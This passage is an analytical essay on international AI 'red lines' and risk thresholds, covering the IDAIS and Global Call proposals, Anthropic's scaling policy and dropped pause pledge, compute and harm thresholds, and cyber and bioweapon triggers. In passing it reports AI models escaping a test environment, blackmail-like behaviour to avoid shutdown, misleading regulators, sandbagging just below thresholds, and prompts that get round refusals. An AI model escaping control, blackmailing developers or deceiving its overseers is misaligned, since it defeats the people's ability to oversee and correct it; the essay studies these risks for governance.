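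The premise is weaker when everyone trusts the same published measurement. Governments could then respond to harm by degrees, or at least put the line near 40, where nothing is lost by drawing it. The premise is even weaker when a graded response can work without full agreement. For example, a country that taxes emissions by the tonne does some good even if its neighbours charge a different rate.

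For climate change, the main problem seems to have been that the line did not bring about enough action, wherever it was drawn. Governments replaced one round number with a lower one, but they still had an incentive to leave the expensive cuts to others. Barrett and Dannenberg therefore recommend treaties that change the incentives directly. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries that did not take part. If enough countries join such a treaty, the rest lose more by staying out than they save. Although damage to the ozone layer comes in degrees, this penalty depends on a difference in kind, because a country either belongs to the treaty or does not.

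## Calls for international red lines on AI

Governments have not yet set a common limit for artificial intelligence. Since 2024, scientists, campaigners and politicians have urged them to agree on "red lines", meaning joint prohibitions. Many argue explicitly that countries can coordinate on such lines, but some of the proposed lines are much sharper than others.

### What each call asked for

In March 2024 senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed red lines as "an international coordination mechanism" and listed five:

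- No AI system should be able to make copies of itself or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- None should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially increase people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.
- None should be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

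The other red lines depend on the ban on misleading regulators, because nobody can enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do. The scientists also proposed denying a country access to global markets unless an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard.

Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The signatories urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers give examples of possible red lines but don't endorse any of them, because they think scientists and diplomats should define them.

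Three more calls came in September 2026. On 7 September Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, asked the countries that develop AI or supply the industry to agree on what the technology must never do. He gave two examples of AI that is "too powerful", a system that escapes its testing environment and one that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

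Two weeks later, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones. The signers, mostly heads of state or government, came from twenty countries and the European Commission, though Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The United States and China were not among the original signers. The leaders wanted mandatory testing before release and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not use the phrase "red lines" or name a threshold, and the only consequence they stated for crossing one was that states would meet.

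On 24 September, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged countries to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable AI systems. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, which also manage the Global Call, joined the statement. After a year of leaving the choice of lines to others, they were now proposing one themselves. Brakel (2026) reports in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* that Türk had urged something similar.

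The diplomacy that followed concentrated on measurement. On 9 November six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits them to a common framework for evaluating frontier models but sets no common limit on risk. The French version, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the urgent aims, while the Canadian version leaves it out.

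The UN held a special summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*. Secretary-General António Guterres has urged countries to set up safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier systems and common methods to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

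### Why campaigners want a shared line

The organisers of the Global Call describe red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They reason that even rival governments want to avoid disasters that cross borders, and that a treaty would stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, similarly argues that countries need a common minimum because competition rewards speed over safety.

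A shared interest in avoiding disaster can make restraint a coordination game, but competition can turn it into a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to each of two countries. If a country that breaks the limit alone gets 3, neither wants to break it while the other complies, and a clear line helps them settle on restraint. If that country gets 5 instead, each will break the limit, however clear the line is, unless someone imposes a penalty of more than 1.

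### Shared worries, different laws

The Global Call's organisers held six workshops in five countries, and report that the same six areas of risk came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

The workshops had the same organisers, which may explain some of the agreement. Agreeing on an area of risk also leaves the specific red line undecided, a bit like agreeing to meet in New York without settling on Grand Central.

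*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined laws, bills, strategies and guidance in places that host no frontier developer, including the European Union, Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Of the 127 prohibitions it found, only one concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerned offensive cyber capabilities. One of the researchers works at The Future Society, so this discouraging result does not come from the campaign's opponents.

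Of the 127 prohibitions, 90 restrict how people use AI, 24 restrict what a system can do and 13 forbid an outcome. None defines a capability level at which it takes effect. More than half specify no way to detect a breach, including 27 of the 39 absolute bans.

Governments write different rules even when they worry about the same risk, such as loss of control over AI. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates forbid AI from autonomously hurting or deceiving humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and an EU code of practice specifies when developers should not proceed. Schwab and colleagues found no common threshold or trigger among these rules.

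The largest group of binding bans in the study falls mostly outside the campaign's six areas. These are EU rules against practices such as scraping facial images and using AI to infer people's political opinions from biometric data. Bans were most common where criminal law or online safety law already provided a model. A government can enforce many of these bans at home without waiting for others, so the case for them depends least on helping countries coordinate. But the study excluded American, Chinese and military rules, which may include some restrictions on weapons and cyberattacks.

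### Kinds of act and degrees in disguise

The table sorts some of the proposed lines by how sharp they are, what other states would have to check, and what a state would give up by respecting them.

| Proposed line | Kind or degree | What others would have to check | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI orders a nuclear launch | Kind | Another state's launch systems | Little, unless it fears a surprise attack |
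| AI poses as a human | Kind | Products on the market | Little |
| AI copies itself without approval | Mostly a kind | The developer's records | Little |
| AI escapes a test | Kind | Reports from whoever ran the test | Perhaps its most capable models |
| AI helps people make bioweapons | Degree | Results of a shared test | Little, for public models |
| AI carries out serious cyberattacks | A kind of act with a degree of harm | Who attacked, and how much damage followed | A useful weapon |
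| AI gains power "unduly" | Degree | Whether the gain was excessive | Depends on the definition |
| AI improves itself | Degree | How developers do their research | Perhaps its lead in AI |

Like "no gas", the rule "no AI may order a nuclear launch" needs no numerical threshold. As the Global Call's organisers point out, the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. Leaders have their own reasons to keep the launch decision for themselves, which may explain why the two rivals could agree but may also mean that the agreement changed little.

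Other states cannot easily check whether a government keeps to this line. Neither country is likely to let inspectors examine its launch systems, and the first visible breach could be a nuclear attack. A government that feared a surprise strike might automate the launch decision to respond faster than people can, and its rival might never find out.

The line is also less sharp in practice. Suppose a system warns an officer of incoming missiles, and she has two minutes to approve a counterattack. A human would formally order the launch, but with little opportunity to disagree with the system. The campaign's example for autonomous weapons has the same problem, because it requires "meaningful human control" and control can be more or less meaningful.

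Türk's examples are events that either happen or don't, but there are already recorded cases that would breach a red line against them. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that one of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face, an outside company. Published tests from more than one lab had also found behaviour resembling blackmail. Other governments mostly depend on developers and testers to disclose such events. If every escape brought a penalty, developers would have a reason to test less or say nothing. Penalising concealment, which is also an act, might work better.

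In the article on the OECD's site, supporters of red lines expect self-replication to be easier to define than power-seeking, because copying involves identifiable actions. They ask whether giving a persuasive answer, or obtaining more computing power for a harmless task, would count as power-seeking. Their tentative definition refers to "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", but someone would still have to decide how much is substantial.

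They suggest marking out what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area through case studies. This could work if one body published the rulings, since governments would then share precedents. If each government judged cases alone, governments would be as unsure of each other's judgments in the grey area as they are when a death toll is near 1%.

### Testing for help with bioweapons

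The Beijing scientists objected only to AI that "substantially" increases people's ability to design such weapons, since almost any biology textbook could help an attacker a little. A human uplift test can measure the increase by comparing how well people perform a task with and without the AI. If 10% of novices succeed without it and 25% succeed with it, someone still has to decide whether the difference is substantial. Two governments running separate tests might also get different success rates with the AI, such as 22% and 28%. Schwab and colleagues found only two provisions that mention uplift tests, one from the EU and one from the UK's AI Security Institute.

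A limit of no help at all would be more conspicuous. The article on the OECD site proposes that AI systems refuse every request for help with biological weapons. But users keep finding prompts that get around such refusals, so the practical question is how often a system fails to refuse.

Suppose a model gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts, and two governments each make 5,000 independent attempts. Each has a 39% chance of seeing at least one failure, so they will reach different verdicts about 48% of the time. A government that sees a failure can be only 39% confident the other has seen one too, well below the two-thirds that France needed before it would punish. With 50,000 attempts each, that confidence rises to over 99%. A limit of zero therefore works like a yes-or-no test only if governments test enough to catch rare failures.

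A government that finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards can also send it to another government to test on the same version of the model, an option governments lack with death tolls. This could give both governments the same evidence, though the first may hesitate to send a rival a method for obtaining weapons instructions.

Rivalry between states should be less of an obstacle for models that anyone can use, since terrorists with a dangerous pathogen could threaten every country. A secret military model is a harder case, because other states could not test it and its owner might want the capability.

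### Limiting self-improvement

A programmer can accept one line of code from an AI system or let it run an entire research project, and none of the many steps in between is an obvious place to stop. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement* addresses the problem of distinguishing routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, a distinction that a call to "limit" self-improvement leaves undefined.

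A ban on any use of AI to build AI would be conspicuous, but it would also forbid everyday programming tools. A ban on AI research with no human involvement would be just as conspicuous, but a company could get around it by keeping one employee involved. The Beijing scientists instead proposed requiring human approval. Inspectors could check whether a human had approved the work, but a manager could approve a month of unsupervised research with one signature.

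Any limit between the extremes would need a shared measurement, such as the share of experiments that no person reviewed, and the evidence for this is held inside companies. Schwab and colleagues cite work on hardware and cryptographic methods for checking how much computing power a developer used for training, without exposing the model. These methods could support a limit on computing power, but they would not show whether people or AI systems designed the experiments. Brakel wants governments to invest more in hardware verification so that a future deal can include both China and the United States.

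States also have the most to gain from breaking this limit. A country that automates research while its rival holds back could pull further ahead, like the country that gets 5 in the example above. The two would disagree about where to set the limit, as the leader and its rival do over long-range missiles. Self-improvement may still be the most important thing to restrict, but the restriction would need inspections and penalties as well as a clear line.

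### Rules anyone can recite

Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks existing rules for AI are too long for most people to understand. In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), an essay republished by the Council on Foreign Relations, he asks for a list of rules short enough to memorise and acceptable to every country that develops AI. His five example rules would keep final authority over AI with people and forbid AI to escape their oversight, deceive, do harm or take advantage of vulnerable people.

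Reif argues that when rules are buried in a long document, people struggle to spot violations and lawyers can argue around the rules. A short list would let ordinary citizens say "that's not allowed" and be understood. This fits Schelling's point that an actor can pledge its reputation only if its audience knows what it promised. Reif accepts that a few sentences cannot replace technical work and regulation. He would limit the list to what is always forbidden and let the people supervising the AI judge behaviour that is sometimes acceptable.

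His list also shows that a short rule can be vague. "Do not cause harm" is easy to remember, but people will disagree about whether an AI system breaks it by helping a company decide whom to fire. They will also disagree about whether an AI that bluffs at poker breaks "do not deceive". A rule that an AI must say it is an AI whenever someone sincerely asks would be almost as easy to remember, and two strangers would more often agree on whether a system had broken it.

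### Whether states can agree

Schwab and colleagues describe two sceptical views of what governments can achieve. Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks countries without frontier developers should focus on how people use AI within their borders. Researchers at Chatham House, a British think tank, argue that private companies hold the data on what models can do, that rivalry rules out binding commitments, and that international institutions lack the power to enforce them. They expect coordination to become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

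Relations between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, give some support to this. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving apart. But the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reports that worries about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting.

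Supporters reply that rivals have agreed to restrict dangerous technologies before. The Global Call's organisers cite the nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties, which states negotiated during the Cold War. They add that the chemical weapons treaty created a body that has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. They also cite the landmine ban treaty, which many countries adopted without the largest military powers.

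These precedents give more reason to expect that states will sign an agreement than that they can check compliance with it. Inspectors can count shells and weigh chemicals, but a developer can alter a model after a test or keep a more capable one private. In the OECD site's article, supporters concede that developers of current language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a red line. They conclude that developers should have to find safer designs, just as the operator of a nuclear plant must show that the plant is safe before starting it. A critic could conclude from the same facts that no major AI power will sign a rule that its own companies cannot meet.

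The landmine treaty is also an imperfect model. Countries that gave up landmines were restraining their own armies, whereas most signers of the leaders' call would be trying to restrain companies based elsewhere. Those companies do want to sell in the signers' markets, and the Beijing scientists' proposal to make market access depend on an audit would use that advantage, much as the Montreal Protocol uses trade restrictions. The proposal would work best if countries with large markets adopted it together, since a small country acting alone might lose access to the newest models.

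These countries could also help provide a shared measurement. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development. Independent groups already test some models before release, but Schwab and colleagues report that developers grant access voluntarily, and often for days rather than weeks. An institution like the one the leaders called for could give every government the same test result at the same time. The leaders named no limits, but limits on AI help with bioweapons or on AI self-improvement would need such an institution.

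### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call sought an agreement between governments by the end of 2026, but they had not reached one by early December. Its organisers had also set out more modest steps for the end of the year, either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Neither the leaders' call nor the Paris Call opened treaty negotiations.

The nearest specific deadlines were American. On 3 December, the Trump administration's AI task force and company leaders agreed to a nonbinding accord with deadlines for four goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and they also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*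 (2026). These auditors might produce better evidence about American models, but China has little reason to rely on auditors that its competitors hired.

Guterres's request for safeguards within a year moves the target to November 2027. The new date gives diplomats a deadline to work towards, but governments that have just let one pass may expect another extension.

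## Capability and compute thresholds for AI in company policies and law

While governments were still discussing common red lines for AI, companies and legislators wrote their own limits. Companies mostly set capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do. Legislators have preferred numbers that are easier to state, such as the computing power used to train a model.

A capability threshold combines a test, a level of performance and a response. For example, a company might let each new model attack a simulated corporate network ten times. If the model took over the network even once, the company would sell access only to customers whose identities it had checked. Other responses include tightening security against theft of the model and halting training.

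### What companies promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues' *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They agreed on this procedure, but each company chose its own thresholds.

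The governments wanted shared thresholds too. By January 2026 nobody had published a set that everyone accepted, as the same group noted in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Their comparison of company policies includes these thresholds for cyberattacks:

| Company | When the threshold applies |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
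| Google DeepMind | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Meta | The model could bring about a named outcome, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network |
| Magic | The model cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, for example in finding unknown software flaws |
| xAI | No cyber threshold yet, only a "basic refusal policy" |

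Magic's threshold contains a number, but applying it still requires an estimate of what an attack would have cost without the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that a single model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm would follow. They cite a December 2025 review of twelve company policies, of which nine had capability thresholds and eight stated conditions for halting development.

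### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments, in September 2023. For instance, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped other developers would adopt similar policies, and that crossing a threshold would be a good moment to persuade companies and governments to act together. In Schelling's terms, it wanted its thresholds to become focal points.

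Capability thresholds in company policies have partly worked. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and in May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. It did so as a precaution, without knowing whether its model had crossed the capability threshold that required them. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

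Anthropic ran trials that compared people's work with and without a model's help, and had set a twofold improvement as its warning sign. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the true figure for any of these models could have been above or below two.

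This resembles the case of the government that estimates civilian deaths at 1.01%. A cautious company can treat 1.97 as 2, but it has little reason to expect its rivals to do the same. Anthropic conceded that its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for joint action.

### The pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a "binary trigger" under which the company would have stopped training at a given threshold unless it could be certain the AI was safe.

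Besides ambiguous tests, Anthropic blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and requirements that no company could meet alone. It cited a RAND report that found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made compliance easy by defining its future safeguards loosely, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead".

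The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires the company to publish safety goals, which it grades itself on, and to write regular risk reports, some of which outsiders must review.

Anthropic's old pledge was easier to abandon than many people thought. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. By July 2026, Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

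A revocable pledge can still lead people to rely on it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical post about the policy of nearly the same name, asks how much Anthropic benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. For example, a researcher might have joined the company because she believed it would stop at the threshold it had set. Pointing her to the warning in the policy would be a poor answer if the company knew most people had overlooked it.

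### Crossing the line in November 2026

Anthropic kept a threshold for AI-accelerated research. As Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a company can reach it in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the usual rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

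Doubling the rate means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year as the year before, and use it three times as efficiently, which together are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice the rate, the increase in one year would be 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because they could still run short of something else, such as computing power.

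Outside evaluators have found these measurements hard to judge. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with too few respondents. In August, Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

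On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy also covers acceleration the company expects but has not yet observed.

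Forecasts have an advantage because measured progress reflects research that has already happened. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had recognised a significant past acceleration only afterwards. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models, along with other information that could help competitors, and METR was not allowed to publish them. Rivals therefore learned that Anthropic believed it had crossed the threshold, but they did not see most of the evidence.

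Crossing the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. The company announced that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports. Its plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work, using AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and testing more systematically whether its models behave as intended. It also made more demanding recommendations for the industry, but wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

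The July version of the policy was still in force in early December. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive had meanwhile proposed principles for laws that would apply to every frontier developer.

### When rivals do not share a commitment

In the earlier sanctions example, France gained by binding itself to punish, because the United States was then better off joining in. Whether a developer gains by binding itself to pause depends on how its rivals would respond.

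A pledge to pause gives a rival a reason to pause too if the rival prefers joint restraint to taking the lead, but a firmer pledge will only make a rival that wants the lead more confident that it can take it.

Anthropic seems to think its rivals would take the lead. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told investors in its October prospectus that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. If so, better tests would not have saved the pledge, because the company would still have had a strong incentive to drop it. But every developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is describing the race accurately or justifying its part in it.

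Anthropic's record fits this account. It kept its commitment to stricter biological safeguards, which it could implement alone "at reasonable costs", but dropped its pledge to pause without ever having had to act on it. One company's history doesn't establish that others would do the same, but it suggests that a public threshold can make a company take manageable measures sooner.

A developer could instead promise to pause if named rivals also paused. It would lose little if they refused, and the promise would reassure them if they were willing. But each developer would need to check whether the others had really stopped, which is difficult for work done inside a company.

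### Training compute as a legal line

Legislators have avoided some of these difficulties by basing thresholds on the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

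A developer can estimate this figure before training begins. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. It would fall above the European line and below the Californian one.

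In 2023, European legislators chose a threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, when outsiders believed that only one or two models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, had passed it. An American executive order that October, since revoked, used 10^26, which was probably high enough to exclude every existing model but include the next generation. California adopted the same threshold as the order.

Both thresholds are powers of ten, which are easy to settle on, though neither has any special importance. When Schelling asked people to name the same amount of money, nearly all of them chose a power of ten. As in the experiment with aces, though, more than one option stood out, and the two governments chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten.

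Compute is also easy to check. Developers keep records of how many chips they used and for how long, so two inspectors with the same records should reach nearly the same total, though they may disagree about whether to count some computing, such as that used to generate training data. In any case, each government enforces its own law and does not have to guess what another will do, so Hoffman and colleagues' theorem gives it no reason to prefer a category. The main benefit of a sharp number here is that developers know in advance which rules apply to them.

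### How well compute tracks danger in 2026

Developers keep getting the same ability from less computing power. If efficiency triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, matching a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both thresholds.

Developers can also make smaller models more capable by training them to imitate a large one, a technique called distillation. Models can do more if they have longer to work on a task. Anterola and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents attacked a simulated corporate network. Raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59% without any additional training compute, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off.

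The compute thresholds have also become less selective. A training run of 10^27 operations, a plausible size for the largest in 2026, is 100 times the European threshold and 10 times the Californian one. The thresholds once covered only the few most capable models, but now the strongest may share a category with much less capable ones.

An outdated compute threshold does less damage here than it would in a ban, because a developer that crosses it must assess risks but need not stop. European regulators can also designate a model below the threshold as risky, and a developer above it can argue that its model is not. Compute is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it can work reasonably well for selecting which models to examine more closely.

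### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California and New York also set thresholds for harm. According to Anterola and colleagues, both states define catastrophic risk as the risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These two figures are arbitrary, but they determine which dangers a developer must plan for.

A harm threshold such as 50 deaths is easy to agree on but hard to apply in advance. Experts could disagree widely about whether a new model might contribute to that many deaths, whereas inspectors with the same records can count the operations used to train it.

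California's damage figure also applies to single incidents, so it leaves out harm that accumulates. If criminals used a model to commit 10,000 thefts of $1 million each, they would steal $10 billion, but no single theft would be large enough to count. For biological weapons, California's threshold is lower than some company thresholds, including one from Anthropic that covers damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

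California fines a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, not for missing a shared standard. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less, much as countries can meet their climate pledges by setting weak ones.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 specialists in August and September 2025 about AI systems that automate AI research. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Twenty of the 25 considered such automation one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the specialists were split on whether to set red lines for it, and even those who supported red lines saw problems with them.

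A more precise red line can track the risk less closely. A forecasting researcher said of runaway self-improvement that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk. Suppose regulators require a halt when a model scores 90% on a programming test. Anyone can check the score, but a model might reach it without being able to plan research, while another that scores 85% might greatly speed up research. Developers could also train a model to stay just below the threshold. A rule against "autonomous self-improvement" is closer to the concern, but inspectors could disagree about whether a company had broken it.

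Thresholds are also hard to time, because a line set too early could prevent useful work and one set too late would not help when it was needed. One researcher at a frontier company thought that AI might automate research without this being "that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have done harm. Anthropic had a related problem in 2023, when it left its highest safety levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards they would need. It restructured the policy before reaching those levels.

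Another researcher at a frontier company expected verification to be "a nightmare". A former frontier company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That is a fair summary of the case for them, because a crude rule is sometimes wrong but everyone can see how it applies.

Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it, and wanted measures such as mandatory reports on how far companies had automated their research. Field and colleagues also write that almost all participants favoured transparency-based measures. Both findings can be true because a person can want reports and red lines. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and they were not a random sample, so the interviews are better evidence of what the arguments are than of how many researchers accept them.

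Reports may also make a red line workable by giving governments the shared figure that a threshold needs. This matters more if companies keep their strongest research models to themselves, as half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected.

But reports do not specify what anyone should do. When Anthropic announced in November that it had crossed its threshold, other developers and governments had not agreed on any response. A participant who prefers "dynamic" governance might reply that developers and governments can decide once they see the evidence. They would then have to negotiate while the companies continued their research, and the leading companies would have the most to lose from an agreement.

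### A common line for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* tries to connect a sharp trigger to a graded measure of harm. Anterola and colleagues want a minimum threshold for every company and a shared procedure for measuring it, though each company could be stricter. One of the researchers works at CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

For cyberattacks they start from expected harm:

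expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success.

They apply this to ten kinds of attack, with and without AI, and add up the differences. For example, they assume criminals make 50,000 attempts a year to take over large companies' networks for ransom, and that each success costs $4 million. If AI increases attempts by 10% and 60% of the extra attempts succeed, the extra harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

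The total depends on who can use the model. These estimates are for a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with the freedom to copy and modify it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
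| The developer's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

A company would have to cut criminals' access to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the extra harm below $1 billion. But the researchers assumed most of the inputs. They lack measurements of how often criminals pass identity checks, get around filters or steal accounts, and they have little data on how often each kind of attack succeeds. They also leave out the help AI gives defenders. They start from $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage, but the true figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

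The proposed trigger is much simpler. Evaluators would give a model 100 million tokens per attempt to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. If the model succeeded even once, its developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. No model had done this before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, succeeded in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one.

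The researchers chose zero over a figure such as 5% because zero is harder to dispute, the same argument Schelling made for "no gas". Under this rule, both OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to respond. Only OpenAI had a cyber threshold, and it introduced new safeguards when GPT-5.5 crossed that threshold. Anthropic's policy did not require it to do the same for Mythos Preview, though a company can restrict a model even when its policy doesn't require it to.

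The estimates of harm do not justify putting the line at zero. By the same calculation, a publicly available model that never completes the attack already adds about $49.9 billion a year in harm, mostly through phishing and other common crimes. A model that succeeds twice in ten attempts adds $55.9 billion. If the limit were $1 billion, models would have crossed it long before they crossed the proposed line. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. It is based on a conspicuous change in what models can do, and the graded measure mainly helps a company decide whom to give access to.

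A single lucky success can also set off the trigger, which the researchers meant to prevent. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with the type of interval they name, one success is enough to meet that requirement. Two governments testing the same model could therefore reach different verdicts unless each ran many trials, as they could when a model only rarely fails to refuse requests about bioweapons. A single official test would also solve the problem, but no existing body has the power to impose one on every company.

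### Biological weapons and automated research

Anterola and colleagues could not set a threshold for biological weapons. They would like one that applies when simulations show that AI has, for example, doubled an attacker's chance of success. The increase would have to come from help with the practical stages that now stop most attackers, because models already help so much with background knowledge that this help no longer distinguishes one model from another. Nobody has published the expert estimates that the simulations would need for each stage, and sophisticated attacks are too rare for researchers to check such estimates against real cases.

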